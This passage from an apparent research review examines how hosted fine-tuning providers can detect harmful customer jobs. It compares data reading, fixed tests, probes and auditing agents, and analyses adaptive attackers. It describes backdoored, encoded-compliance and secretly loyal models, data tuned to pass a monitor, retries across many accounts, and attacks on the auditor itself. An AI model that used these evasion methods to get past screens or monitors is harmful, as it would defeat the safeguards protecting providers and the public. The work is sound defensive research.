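They tested it on nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned covertly, through encoded text, to comply with harmful requests. These models behaved normally on plain text, so a fixed list of plain questions would probably have cleared them all. A language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses for each model, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. Over five runs per model, the success rate was 57.8%, and seven of the nine models had at least one success. The adapter's answers described the models' failure to refuse harmful requests but never mentioned the encoding.

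This is impressive, since the adapter's training included nothing like encoded text. But the method always produces five guesses, even for an honest customer's model. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false-positive rate and often wrongly attributes behaviours from its own training to other models. They had no harmless 70-billion-parameter models to use as controls. In a related test, 33.0% of the adapter's answers about two deliberately underperforming models described them as such, but so did 15.8% of its answers about models that weren't underperforming deliberately. A provider therefore can't treat the 57.8% as a detection rate, because nobody knows how often harmless models would fail the same test.

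The adapter works better as an investigator's tool. On AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, an auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for an agent with the next-best tool. The method also improved with model size, with correct descriptions among Qwen3 models rising from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. A provider would need to build a new adapter for each base model, but could then apply it cheaply to every job on that model.

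### Localize-and-Detect: comparing the models task by task

Sun and colleagues looked for a different kind of attack, in which a model inserts planted content whenever it performs a certain task, such as mentioning a particular country in every poem. The customer could be the victim of this attack if someone else had tampered with the data they collected.

Their method starts with a list of 141 tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. For every prompt, the base model writes a short continuation. At each word, the method compares the probabilities that the two models give to what comes next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

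$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{tuned}} \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\Vert\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{tuned}} + p_{\text{base}})$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. $D$ is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The three tasks with the highest average $D$ go on to the second stage, where both models write many replies to each prompt. The method flags the trained model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its replies to a task and in none of the base model's.

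The complete method identified the right task for 56 of 108 tampered 8-billion-parameter Llama models and 61 of 108 tampered 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Many of the misses were models in which the attack had mostly failed. Of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their replies, the method caught 45.

The method flagged one of 30 harmless models, because the phrase "make sure" kept turning up in that model's summaries. With so few harmless models, the true false-alarm rate could be from almost zero to about 17%. Narrowing the list to three tasks was needed to keep false alarms low, since the second stage flagged 21 of the 30 when it was run on all 141 tasks.

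The attacked task also has to be on the list. With that task removed, the method classified 100 of the 108 tampered Llama models as clean. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can read the training data and draw up the list from it, an advantage that Sun and colleagues didn't assume.

Hidden states were less useful than word probabilities for finding the attacked task. Word probabilities put it in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 25 for hidden states and 29 for another internal signal. The researchers found all 108 with internal signals only when they could also compare with models trained on clean data for the same task, which a provider wouldn't normally have. Access to a model's internals evidently doesn't guarantee a better test, though this doesn't contradict Parekh's results, since the attacks and methods were different.

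Sun and colleagues also tried an existing trigger scanner. It gets the model to produce text, picks out recurring strings, and checks whether adding one of them to a prompt changes the model's behaviour. The scanner found the trigger in two of the four models that had one. It flagged none of the 18 models with planted content tied to a task, which had no trigger string to find.

### Activation probes: recognising harmful requests

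Youstra and colleagues ask whether a model's hidden states reveal that a request is harmful, even when the text is encoded. Their probe is a simple formula that uses the hidden state at the end of a prompt to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. They trained it on labelled prompts, using hidden states from many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Some had learned ordinary tasks, and others had learned to answer harmful requests in an encoding.

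On models with harmful training, the probe recognised 96.8% to 100% of the encoded harmful requests, including those in encodings it hadn't seen. OpenAI's moderation classifier recognised almost none. A strong language model told to watch for encoded messages caught every request in some encodings but only 45.8% in another. On models with harmless training, the probe's accuracy was at least 99.6%, though the researchers describe its false-positive rates as "low to moderate".

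These figures are for single prompts, and the researchers designed the probe to monitor a model in use. It can respond only when someone sends a harmful request, so a tester who doesn't know the encoding would have no encoded requests to try. The researchers suggest that a provider could use the scores to reject a whole dataset. For instance, the provider could run the trained model over the customer's rows and count how many the probe flags, but the published results don't include such a test.

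The probe also needed some encoded text in its training data. When trained on plain text alone, it did poorly on unfamiliar encodings, but adding a single family of encodings improved it greatly. Youstra and colleagues haven't tested the probe against attackers who try to evade it.

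## Which catches more when both are tried on the same jobs?

In the main study that tried both on the same jobs, reading the data caught slightly more than sending the trained model a fixed set of harmful requests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, using the data to decide what to ask the model caught about twice as much as either method. But the study covers only 13 models, and some of its figures depend on one or two audits of harmless models.

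### Thirteen models and one auditor

Egler and colleagues, whose auditing agent has already come up several times, fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were harmful:

- Two learned to drop their refusals when a particular system message was present.
- One learned the same thing from rows that made up 1% of an otherwise ordinary dataset.
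- Two learned to answer harmful requests in encoded text.
- One learned to write insecure code, which can lead to emergent misalignment.
- One learned to write insecure code only after a trigger.
- One learned from lists of numbers written by a misaligned model (subliminal learning).

The researchers copied these attacks from earlier publications. They confirmed that each model gave harmful replies to someone who knew how to ask. All eight had got past OpenAI's own checks.

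The five harmless models learned from Alpaca, HelpSteer, a dataset linking proteins to diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with no extra training. The researchers wanted it to handle new attacks, so they didn't name any particular attack in its instructions. It had to compare the trained model with the base model, test specific suspicions, and finish with a risk score from 0 (no risk) to 10 (severe and systematic failure). It also had to consider whether harmful replies were specific enough to be useful or just incoherent.

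Egler and colleagues then varied the agent's tools. The agent could read single rows, get a summary of the whole file, put its own questions to both models, run the 330 harmful requests unchanged, run a version tailored to the data, or execute Python code, which it used mostly for encoding and decoding. With each set of tools, it audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The detection rate here is the share of harmful-model audits in which the agent flagged the model, so a harmful model flagged in 10 of its 20 audits counts as half caught.

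### What each set of tools caught

The columns show the detection rate at three false-alarm rates:

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Fixed test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questioning and fixed test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questioning and tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
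| Data, questioning and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questioning, tailored test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was nearly useless. The agent could ask anything, but it had no reason to try the right system message, encoding or trigger.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, reading the data succeeded in 37 of 160 audits and the fixed test in 31, a difference too small to show which is better. At a 5% rate, the gap was wider, at 69 to 47.

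Surprisingly, questioning the models added nothing to reading the data, and may even have hurt. This is probably because it also turned up faults in the harmless models. Egler and colleagues found that extra tools made the harmful models' scores higher and more consistent, but also raised the scores of some harmless ones. A check improves only if the first effect is larger than the second.

The agent did much better with combinations that included a systematic test. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 35.6% with the data, free questioning and the fixed test, and 47.7% when the tailored test replaced the fixed one.

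### The data as a guide to the questions

The table draws on excerpts that Egler and colleagues published from the agent's reports. It compares how often the harmful models gave harmful replies to plain requests and to requests the agent had tailored to the training data. Each row comes from a single audit.

| Harmful model | Plain requests | Tailored requests |
|---|---|---|
| System message, first job | 10.0% | 84.0% |
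| System message, second job | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| System message, 1% of rows | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| Insecure code with a trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Encoded text, harder encoding | 14.3% | 34.7% |

For comparison, the harmless models gave harmful replies to between 1.7% and 7.3% of requests in the same kind of test. On plain requests, three of the five harmful models in the table fall within or below that range, so no threshold could separate them from the harmless ones. After tailoring, all five are far above that range.

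The agent needed both the training file and tests of the model to catch the case with 1% bad rows. The summary of the file turned up the rare rows, and the agent saw that they shared a system message. When it put that message in front of harmful requests, the model gave harmful replies to 51.0% of them, compared with 5.3% for the base model given the same message. The customer's training, rather than the message alone, must therefore have made the difference. Reading the file would only have made the agent suspicious, and the plain test, without the message, would have found nothing wrong.

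This also explains how the combination can catch more than the two checks run separately. If data inspection and the fixed test were run independently, with no false alarms from either, they would together catch at most 18.7% (18.1% + 0.6%), and only if they never caught the same job. The agent with the data, questioning and the tailored test caught 45.3% with no false alarms.

Tailoring's advantage over the fixed test disappears at a 5% false-alarm rate, where the two sets of tools caught 57.6% and 58.8%. One possible reason is that the agent suspected much the same jobs either way, but needed the tailored test to be confident enough to score them above the harmless ones. It could also tailor single questions by hand in both cases, so even the fixed-test version had some guidance from the data.

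Tailoring cannot help when the data contains no clue. The model trained on lists of numbers was the hardest to detect. In one audit it gave harmful replies to 4.3% of plain requests, compared with 5.3% for its base model. The agent gave it a score of 6 because the model would continue a sequence of harmful words, although the base model did that too. When the agent did flag this model, it was often because it mistook the instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to break the safeguards. Those detections count as successes, but a harmless dataset with the same instruction might have got the same score.

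### Ten audits and a final reviewer

Two audits of the same model could produce quite different scores, partly because an agent may fixate on the few rows it happened to open. Egler and colleagues therefore tried pooling several audits. Ten agents audit the job separately, then a final auditor receives their conclusions, can read their full transcripts, investigates further and gives the only score used.

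They tested this with just two tools, reading single rows and questioning the models:

| | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Ten audits and a final auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The pooled version comes close to the 56.2% a single agent achieved with every tool. I put more weight on its 49.4% with no false alarms, because that result doesn't depend on choosing a threshold that lets exactly one harmless audit through.

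It isn't clear which part of the design helps. Ten agents open more rows than one, so they are more likely to find a rare pattern, and the final auditor can discard a suspicion that only one agent had. A provider could make rare patterns easier to find with less compute by giving one agent a summary of the whole file, which more than doubled its detection rate. Averaging the ten scores would also take less compute than a final investigation and might achieve much of the same improvement.

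### One false alarm in a hundred

The study's 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged one harmless audit and 90 of the 160 harmful ones. At a threshold of 10, it flagged no harmless audits but only 10 harmful ones. If it had given one more harmless audit a 9, a provider that insisted on a 1% false-alarm rate would have had to raise the threshold to 10, and the detection rate would have dropped from 56.2% to 6.2%.

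Something like this probably explains the odd 4.2% in the first table, which is for the set of tools with everything except Python. When no false alarms are allowed, that set catches nothing, so at least one harmless audit must have scored as high as any harmful one. Being able to run code is unlikely to explain a difference of 52 percentage points, especially since the sets with and without Python are within a point of each other at a 5% false-alarm rate.

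Some of the figures also aren't rates that a provider could get. For example, 20.3% of 160 audits is 32.5 audits. The figure is presumably a linear interpolation between two real thresholds, one with no false alarms and 5.6% detection, and another with two false alarms and, by my arithmetic, 35% detection. So the small difference between 23.1% for the data alone and 20.3% for the data with questioning means little. The results at a 5% false-alarm rate are steadier because they depend on about five harmless audits instead of one. At that rate, all four sets of tools that combined the data with a systematic test caught between 57.6% and 60.1%.

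The 100 audits cover only five datasets, so they aren't independent. If they were, one flag would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. But even if the agent reliably passes all five datasets, up to $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or about 45%, of harmless datasets could still be of a kind that it regularly flags, by the same formula that bounded a model's failure rate after a clean test. Real customers' data surely includes many kinds that these five don't represent.

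A provider should also expect less than 56.2% because that figure comes from the best of nine sets of tools, and the researchers set the threshold using the same audits they then scored. The agent may also have recognised some of the attacks. The model with a trigger got some of the highest scores, and Egler and colleagues suspect that this is because Claude had read about such "sleeper agents" during its training, which wouldn't help it recognise an unpublished attack.

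But these eight attacks are unusually hard to detect, so 56.2% could also be too low an estimate for all the harmful jobs a provider receives.

### False alarms that may have been correct

Some harmless models scored high for good reasons, most clearly the protein model. Its training data was ordinary biology, and the agent found nothing adversarial in it. But when the agent asked about a protein's potential as a weapon, the trained model analyzed it, whereas the base model refused. The trained model also confidently named diseases for sequences it had never seen. The agent gave it a 6 in the published audit, and Egler and colleagues attribute its high scores to the risk of false medical information.

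The model trained on insecure code for teaching also got a 6. In its training data, every request for insecure code came with a legitimate reason. But the agent reported that when asked for an ordinary contact form, the model wrote less secure code than the base model and gave no warning. That would matter to a company using the model to build websites.

As with the tutoring company, whether these high scores are mistakes depends on what the provider is looking for. Counting them as correct could lower the measured false-alarm rate without any change to the agent.

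Other cases are weaker. The agent got the Alpaca model to answer a disguised request for ways to destroy property, which the base model refused, but the answer was a list of words such as "arson" and "graffiti". In the published audit, the agent sensibly gave this model a 2. The agent is told to consider whether a reply would be useful to anyone, which probably prevents many false alarms of this kind.

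### Changing the auditor

The choice of language model matters, though the evidence for how much is thin. Egler and colleagues repeated the audits with OpenAI's o3 and with Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, using only the data and free questioning. At a 1% false-alarm rate, o3 caught 16.6% and Claude caught 20.3%, a difference well within the noise. Qwen gave the harmless models suitably low scores but couldn't draw out the harmful behaviour, so it missed the attacks. Claude was best at drawing it out, but it also raised the most suspicion about harmless models.

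They didn't use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle encoded text and questions about dangerous weapons. A provider that audits with its own model could presumably relax these safeguards, but one that buys access to another company's model might need permission.

All these auditors are old by now. Newer ones should be better at the reasoning that tailoring needs, since Egler and colleagues attribute the agent's success with encoded data to models' recent improvement at learning from a few examples. But nobody seems to have published a rerun of the full comparison with a 2026 model. A stronger auditor would also be better at breaking harmless models, so its detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate could improve less than its skill. Newer models also aren't automatically good at judging data. When Chen and colleagues asked leading 2026 models to forecast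 faults from a dataset, the results were close to chance.

Egler and colleagues expected that access to the model's internal states would also help. Parekh's CANARY uses these states, but outsiders can't try it on these 13 models because OpenAI doesn't give customers access to them. Results from Shenoy and colleagues suggest some caution about how much such access helps. In their tests on models with hidden behaviours, an agent with the best of the older tools for reading internal states succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 53% for an agent with the best tool that didn't need them. Only their own introspection adapter did better than 53%. The agents had ten guesses per model, so these figures aren't comparable to detection rates for fine-tuning jobs.

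### A second comparison

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, also tried both approaches on the same models, and screening the data caught more, by a wider margin. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held certain extreme views. The harmful behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition and almost never in similar conversations that didn't.

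The researchers questioned the models in five ways, with 30 replies for each model and method. They also varied how much the questioner knew:

- A questioner who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never detected it.
- Knowing which users set off the behaviour didn't help either.
- A questioner who knew the politician's name detected it in at most 17% of replies.

An automated auditing agent did no better without the name. Its scores for these models were about the same as for untrained ones.

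Lamerton and Roger then trained three more models on data in which only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the conversations were harmful. The behaviour still appeared in 55% to 65% of matching conversations. This time, even knowing the politician's name raised detection to at most 3.3%.

To inspect the data, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate them from 1 to 5 for concern:

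| Harmful share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Haiku found at least one harmful conversation in every file, while questioning without the politician's name found nothing. Lamerton and Roger conclude that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

That would cause many false alarms in practice. In each sample, Haiku also gave the top rating to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a sample of 100 from a clean file would contain at least one top-rated conversation almost 90% of the time. This estimate is based on very few conversations, and the harmless ones came from WildChat, a collection of real chats with AI models that is probably rougher than most customers' data. The researchers didn't run the monitor on a clean file, so we don't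 know its false-alarm rate for whole jobs. The harmful conversations were also fairly easy to spot, since they openly encouraged extreme acts.

The study supports using the data to guide testing, though a vague hint may not be enough. Knowing the politician's name barely helped with the diluted models, but conversations structured like the harmful training examples brought out the behaviour more than half the time. A tester who finds a suspicious conversation should therefore imitate its whole structure, including the kind of user and how the discussion escalates, instead of just asking about the politician it mentions.

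The tester also needs a control. When the auditing agent knew both the politician and the condition, even an untrained model sometimes produced replies that looked loyal. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the test with four other politicians. In one version, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 18% of replies about the right politician and 4% to 8% of replies about the others. A provider would therefore need to test the base model with the same prompts and the trained model with a harmless substitute for the suspected trigger.

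### How far the ranking carries over

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which the data contains the replies that the customer wants. The same tools may not do best elsewhere. The 56 altered models in *AuditBench* (2026), which Shenoy and colleagues used, differ in how they learned their hidden behaviour and how they learned to conceal it, and tools that worked on one type often failed on another. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations, which are closer to what most fine-tuning customers upload.

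The ranking could also change when the provider runs a cheaper stand-in instead of the real model. Chen and colleagues compared their data-reading forecaster with two methods that used the results of training weaker models on the same dataset. One showed those results to a leading language model and asked for a forecast, and the other took a majority vote among the weaker models. The data-reading forecaster beat both, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the outcomes of earlier training runs, while the language models had only a prompt. Still, the result fits the evidence that small models often fail to develop the faults of larger ones. It suggests that a provider who can't afford to test the real model may do better to spend the money on reading the file.

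## What happens when attackers adapt to the screen?

A detection rate measured on known attacks overstates how well a screen protects a provider, because real attackers can use new attacks and try again after a refusal. The best rate in the last section, 56.2%, comes from eight attacks that were already in the literature when Egler and colleagues built their auditing agent, so none of them was designed to get past it.

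### Attacks designed around a defence

The clearest measurements of how much adaptation helps attackers come from a related problem, defending models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads while working for someone else). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences. In the original evaluations of most of them, almost no attacks had succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence and run with a lot of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were separate detectors, much like a moderation classifier. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

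This effect may differ in size for fine-tuning. An attacker testing prompts can make many attempts with little effort, and the automated attack on the detectors also received the detector's confidence score each time. Each fine-tuning attempt requires a training run, and no provider described above reports a score. Nasr and colleagues also think detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers. A detection rate on published attacks is a reasonable estimate of how well a detector protects against people who copy them.

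Some attackers do adapt. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), sophisticated and persistent attackers "continuously test our safeguards". The seven kinds of misuse it covers include cyberattacks, influence operations and fraud, but not harmful fine-tuning, so we don't know how common such attackers are among fine-tuning customers.

### Data refined against a monitor

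Anthropic has tested what happens when an attacker can practise on a data screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce training examples that would make a small research model misaligned and also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on real training data. Claude could test its examples on the monitor as it worked. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly with examples that presented the bad behaviour as fiction or role-play.

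The experiment shows that data can pass a competent screen and still do harm, and that a language model can search for such data. An attacker's patience used to limit how many versions of a dataset they would try, and automation weakens that limit. But the researchers call the game "deliberately one-sided". A customer of a hosted service normally can't practise on the provider's private monitor, and Anthropic uses this kind of monitor as only one of several defences. The experiment also doesn't show that the same data would corrupt a large model or get past a sandbox test.

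The defender can use the same method. Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest using such examples to test and improve future monitors. But honest customers also train models on fiction. A games studio might upload menacing dialogue to create convincing villains, and a monitor made stricter about fiction could flag the studio more often.

### Three tries instead of one

Suppose a screen catches 56.2% of harmful jobs and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

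$$1 - 0.562^3 \approx 82\%$$

On average the attacker needs $1/0.438$, or about 2.3, attempts. The same calculation for better screens gives these chances of at least one success:

| Detection rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.2% | 44% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

A provider would need to catch about 96.5% of attempts to keep an attacker's chance of getting through in three tries below 10%. No method in the earlier comparison comes close to that at a low false-alarm rate.

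Limiting attempts is therefore important. If the provider closes an account at the first detection, the attacker has a 44% chance of success per account, no matter how many jobs they planned to submit.

But closing accounts is hard on honest customers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a customer who trains a new model every week would have about a 41% chance of losing the account within a year, if false alarms were independent. If the provider allowed one retry before closing the account, an honest customer would lose it only after two false refusals in a row, which has a 0.01% chance, but the attacker's chance of success would rise from 44% to 68%. The provider could also pay a person to review each flag before closing an account.

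### Why attempts aren't independent

Attackers can learn from failure. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), which is about attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, gives a more general formula. If $a_j$ is the chance that attempt $j$ passes after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of success within $R$ attempts is

$$q = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R}(1 - a_j)$$

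If $a_j$ stays at 43.8%, this is the calculation above. If the attacker learns enough from each refusal to raise the chance to 55% and then 65%, at least one of three attempts succeeds 91% of the time. If the attacker resubmits an identical file to a check that always gives the same answer, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are zero and the retries always fail. An auditing agent falls somewhere in between, because its score for the same job varies from one audit to the next.

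The 56.2% is also an average, and Egler and colleagues found that their auditor caught some attacks far less often than others. Anyone can read which ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an auditor catches half the kinds of attack 90% of the time and the other half 22.4% of the time, which averages 56.2%. An attacker who picks a kind at random and sticks with it gets through within three attempts 63% of the time, which is less than the simple calculation predicts. But an attacker who knows which kinds the auditor tends to miss gets through 78% of the time on the first attempt and 99% within three.

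### What an attempt costs

Attempts also cost money. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 per fine-tuning job on OpenAI's service, so at 2.3 attempts a harmful model would cost an attacker about $275. That might discourage someone acting on a whim, but not a criminal group. The cost also depends on whether the provider charges for rejected jobs. Microsoft doesn't, which is fair to customers whose jobs it wrongly refuses but means an attacker pays only for the attempt that works.

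According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a filter loses the advantage it has on single attempts when attackers can retry and use feedback, unless the service can link the attempts or make each one take significant money or effort. Closing an account does both only if the attacker can't easily get another.

Some attackers can use thousands of accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes campaigns, reported by Anthropic, in which people collected a model's answers in bulk or resold access to it. One campaign used more than 3,500 accounts over three months. Another passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. A rate of 44% per account offers no protection against an operation of that size.

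Anthropic linked the accounts in the first campaign because they all used the same fixed prompt. The second kind of campaign is harder to spot because each account forwards the requests of ordinary users. A provider can look for links by slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. But a legitimate team with backup accounts set off this test 82% to 98% of the time, and a twelve-week test would be far too slow to stop a single fine-tuning job.

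Fine-tuning gives the provider more evidence, because each attempt includes a whole dataset. If several new accounts submit files that closely resemble one the provider has just refused, it can treat them as retries by the same person. To do this, it has to keep something from the refused file, whereas Microsoft keeps only the verdict. A provider could store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, instead of the text. But an exact fingerprint would catch only unchanged resubmissions, and one that tolerates edits would sometimes match files from honest customers who used the same public dataset.

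### What a refusal reveals

An attacker learns from any refusal that this version of the data failed. A plain yes or no carries at most one bit of information. Separate verdicts in OpenAI's 13 categories could in theory carry up to 13 bits, but usually far fewer, because most categories would pass. A score would be even more useful to the attacker, since it would show whether a small change had helped even if both versions were refused.

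The timing of a refusal also helps attackers, because a refusal before training suggests that the problem was in the data, while one afterwards suggests that it was in the model's behaviour. The provider could hide this by holding back every verdict until training would have finished, but an honest customer with a simple problem in the file would then wait needlessly to hear about it.

Honest customers already struggle with vague messages, as the developers on OpenAI's forum did. A customer who doesn't know which categories failed can't easily repair the model, and may guess at changes and resubmit. Harmless retries after false refusals add to the requests that a service has to judge, according to the study of decomposition attacks.

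Secrecy also has limited value against a skilled attacker. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, even with little information about the system and little feedback from it. An attacker whose fine-tuning job passes the screen can also query the resulting model, and limiting what the provider's messages reveal cannot prevent that.

A sensible compromise is for the provider to explain accidental damage in detail but say less when it suspects an attack. If a model has lost some of its refusals after training on ordinary homework answers, the provider can name the affected categories and suggest a repair. If the auditor finds what looks like a planted trigger, the provider can refuse the job with only a general explanation and offer human review. Attackers will pretend to be careless customers, so the provider might also limit how many detailed reports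 a new account can get. The provider can do all this without revealing its thresholds, its test questions or the exact rows that caused the refusal.

The provider should also avoid basing its decision on a tool that anyone can run in private. Customers can use OpenAI's public classifier to fix problems before uploading, but attackers can do the same without leaving a trace on the fine-tuning service. Egler and colleagues have published the code for their auditing agent, which is good for research, but a provider that uses it unchanged should expect attackers to have practised on it.

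### Attacks on the auditor itself

An auditing agent is a language model that reads text an attacker may have written. Egler and colleagues expect future attacks to use data that the agent can't understand or that distracts it, including data meant to mislead the agent rather than to train the model. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

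Those failed attempts should give a provider some reassurance because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, the people who propose a defence are often best placed to find its weaknesses. But several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had targeted this same general problem of planted instructions, and had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests.

Adding more auditors helps less than it might seem. Ten copies of one model will probably share a weakness, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones. Limiting what the auditor can decide by itself would be more useful. For example, if the trained model gives many more harmful replies than the base model in a fixed test, the job could go to a human reviewer even if the auditor's final score is low. An attacker would then have to change the model's measured behaviour as well as the auditor's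 score. The attacker could also target the judge that scores the replies, since Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges can be misled.

### Better models help both sides

A defence can improve without anyone redesigning it, as has happened with encoded training data. When Halawi and colleagues introduced the encoding attack in 2024, models of the time couldn't work out the encodings from examples. A year later, the auditor used by Egler and colleagues could work out both encodings they tried, though it was less reliable on the harder one, which required tracking word order over long passages.

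There is some reason to expect this trend to continue. Encoded data works only if the model in training can learn the code, so an auditor at least as capable as that model has a good chance of learning it too. The auditor is still at a disadvantage, because it sees a few dozen examples while training may use thousands. Greater capability alone also won't help an auditor interpret data that carries no readable message, such as the number lists in subliminal learning.

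A hosted model stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can audit it again as auditors improve and withdraw it if it fails. An attacker therefore has to get past future screens to keep using a harmful model, though they can do a lot of harm in the meantime. The provider also needs the training file to audit an old job properly, and the customer may have deleted it.

The same improvement helps attackers, as the Anthropic experiment shows. Good results from audits without an adaptive opponent aren't enough to show that audits work against one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's methods for auditing its own models before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs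 to conceal what they were doing. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and two harmless models are too few to give a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate.

### Testing on attacks the screen hasn't met

A provider can get a more realistic estimate of a screen's detection rate by keeping some kinds of attack out of the screen's development. If engineers tune the screen on obedience training and encoded text, they should test it on another kind of attack, such as hidden triggers. Holding back a few datasets of a kind they have already seen is a much weaker test.

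*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* partially tests how well detectors handle attackers who adapt. Its benchmark contains both harmless and harmful fine-tuning jobs, and tests detectors first on new encodings from familiar families and then on new families. The test is only partial because all the attacks use encoded text.

The provider can test the screen on each held-out kind of attack only once, because that kind becomes part of the design as soon as the engineers see the result and fix the screen. The number of kinds tested matters more than the number of datasets. If a screen catches all ten unfamiliar kinds in a test, up to about 26% of such kinds could still escape it, by the same formula as for a clean sandbox test.

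Test data should also come from a later period than the data used in development. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much this matters for malware on Android phones. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known classifiers in two ways. In the first, they mixed all three years together and split the apps at random. In the second, they trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016. These are the F1 scores (1 is perfect):

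| | Random split | Trained on the past, tested on the future |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Second classifier | 0.83 | 0.32 |

A random split makes the task easier because it is likely to put at least one member of every malware family in the training set. In real use, new families appear after the classifier is trained. Even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time, according to the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024).

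An auditing agent has to be tested on attacks that are newer than its language model's training data. Otherwise it may recognise an attack because it has read the paper, as Egler and colleagues suspect happened with "sleeper agents". The harmful and harmless jobs in the test should also come from the same period. Pendlebury and colleagues warn that when malware and harmless software come from different periods, a classifier may learn to recognise the date instead of the malware. A fine-tuning screen tested on attacks from 2026 and public datasets from 2023 could also be telling them apart by date.

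### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

The engineers should set the threshold using recent harmless fine-tuning jobs before they see any results on the new attacks. If they adjust it afterwards, they can always catch the new attacks by refusing a larger number of honest customers. After every fix, they need to measure the false-alarm rate again.

A summary score can hide this problem. Pendlebury and colleagues also tried an unrealistic mixture of apps that was 90% malware in both training and testing. With the dates still in the right order, the two classifiers scored 0.94 and 0.96, up from 0.58 and 0.32. But a program that flagged every app in that mixture would score about 0.95. A detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids this flaw, because flagging everything would raise the false-alarm rate to 100%.

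The test should also include the doubtful cases. Pendlebury and colleagues excluded apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 13% of the collection they drew on, because labeling them either malicious or benign might have been unfair to some classifiers. That is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but a provider has to decide about the abusive-posts dataset and the over-compliant tutor, so it should count such cases separately.

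### A red team with a stated budget

Held-out attacks are fixed, so they don't show how attackers would adapt to the screen. The provider therefore also needs a red team, a group of people who try to break it. A report that the red team found no way through means little unless the provider also states how many jobs and accounts the team used, how much money and working time it spent, and what it knew about the screen. The provider can then publish the share of attacks that got through after one, ten and a hundred submissions, which would replace the simple retry calculation with a measurement.

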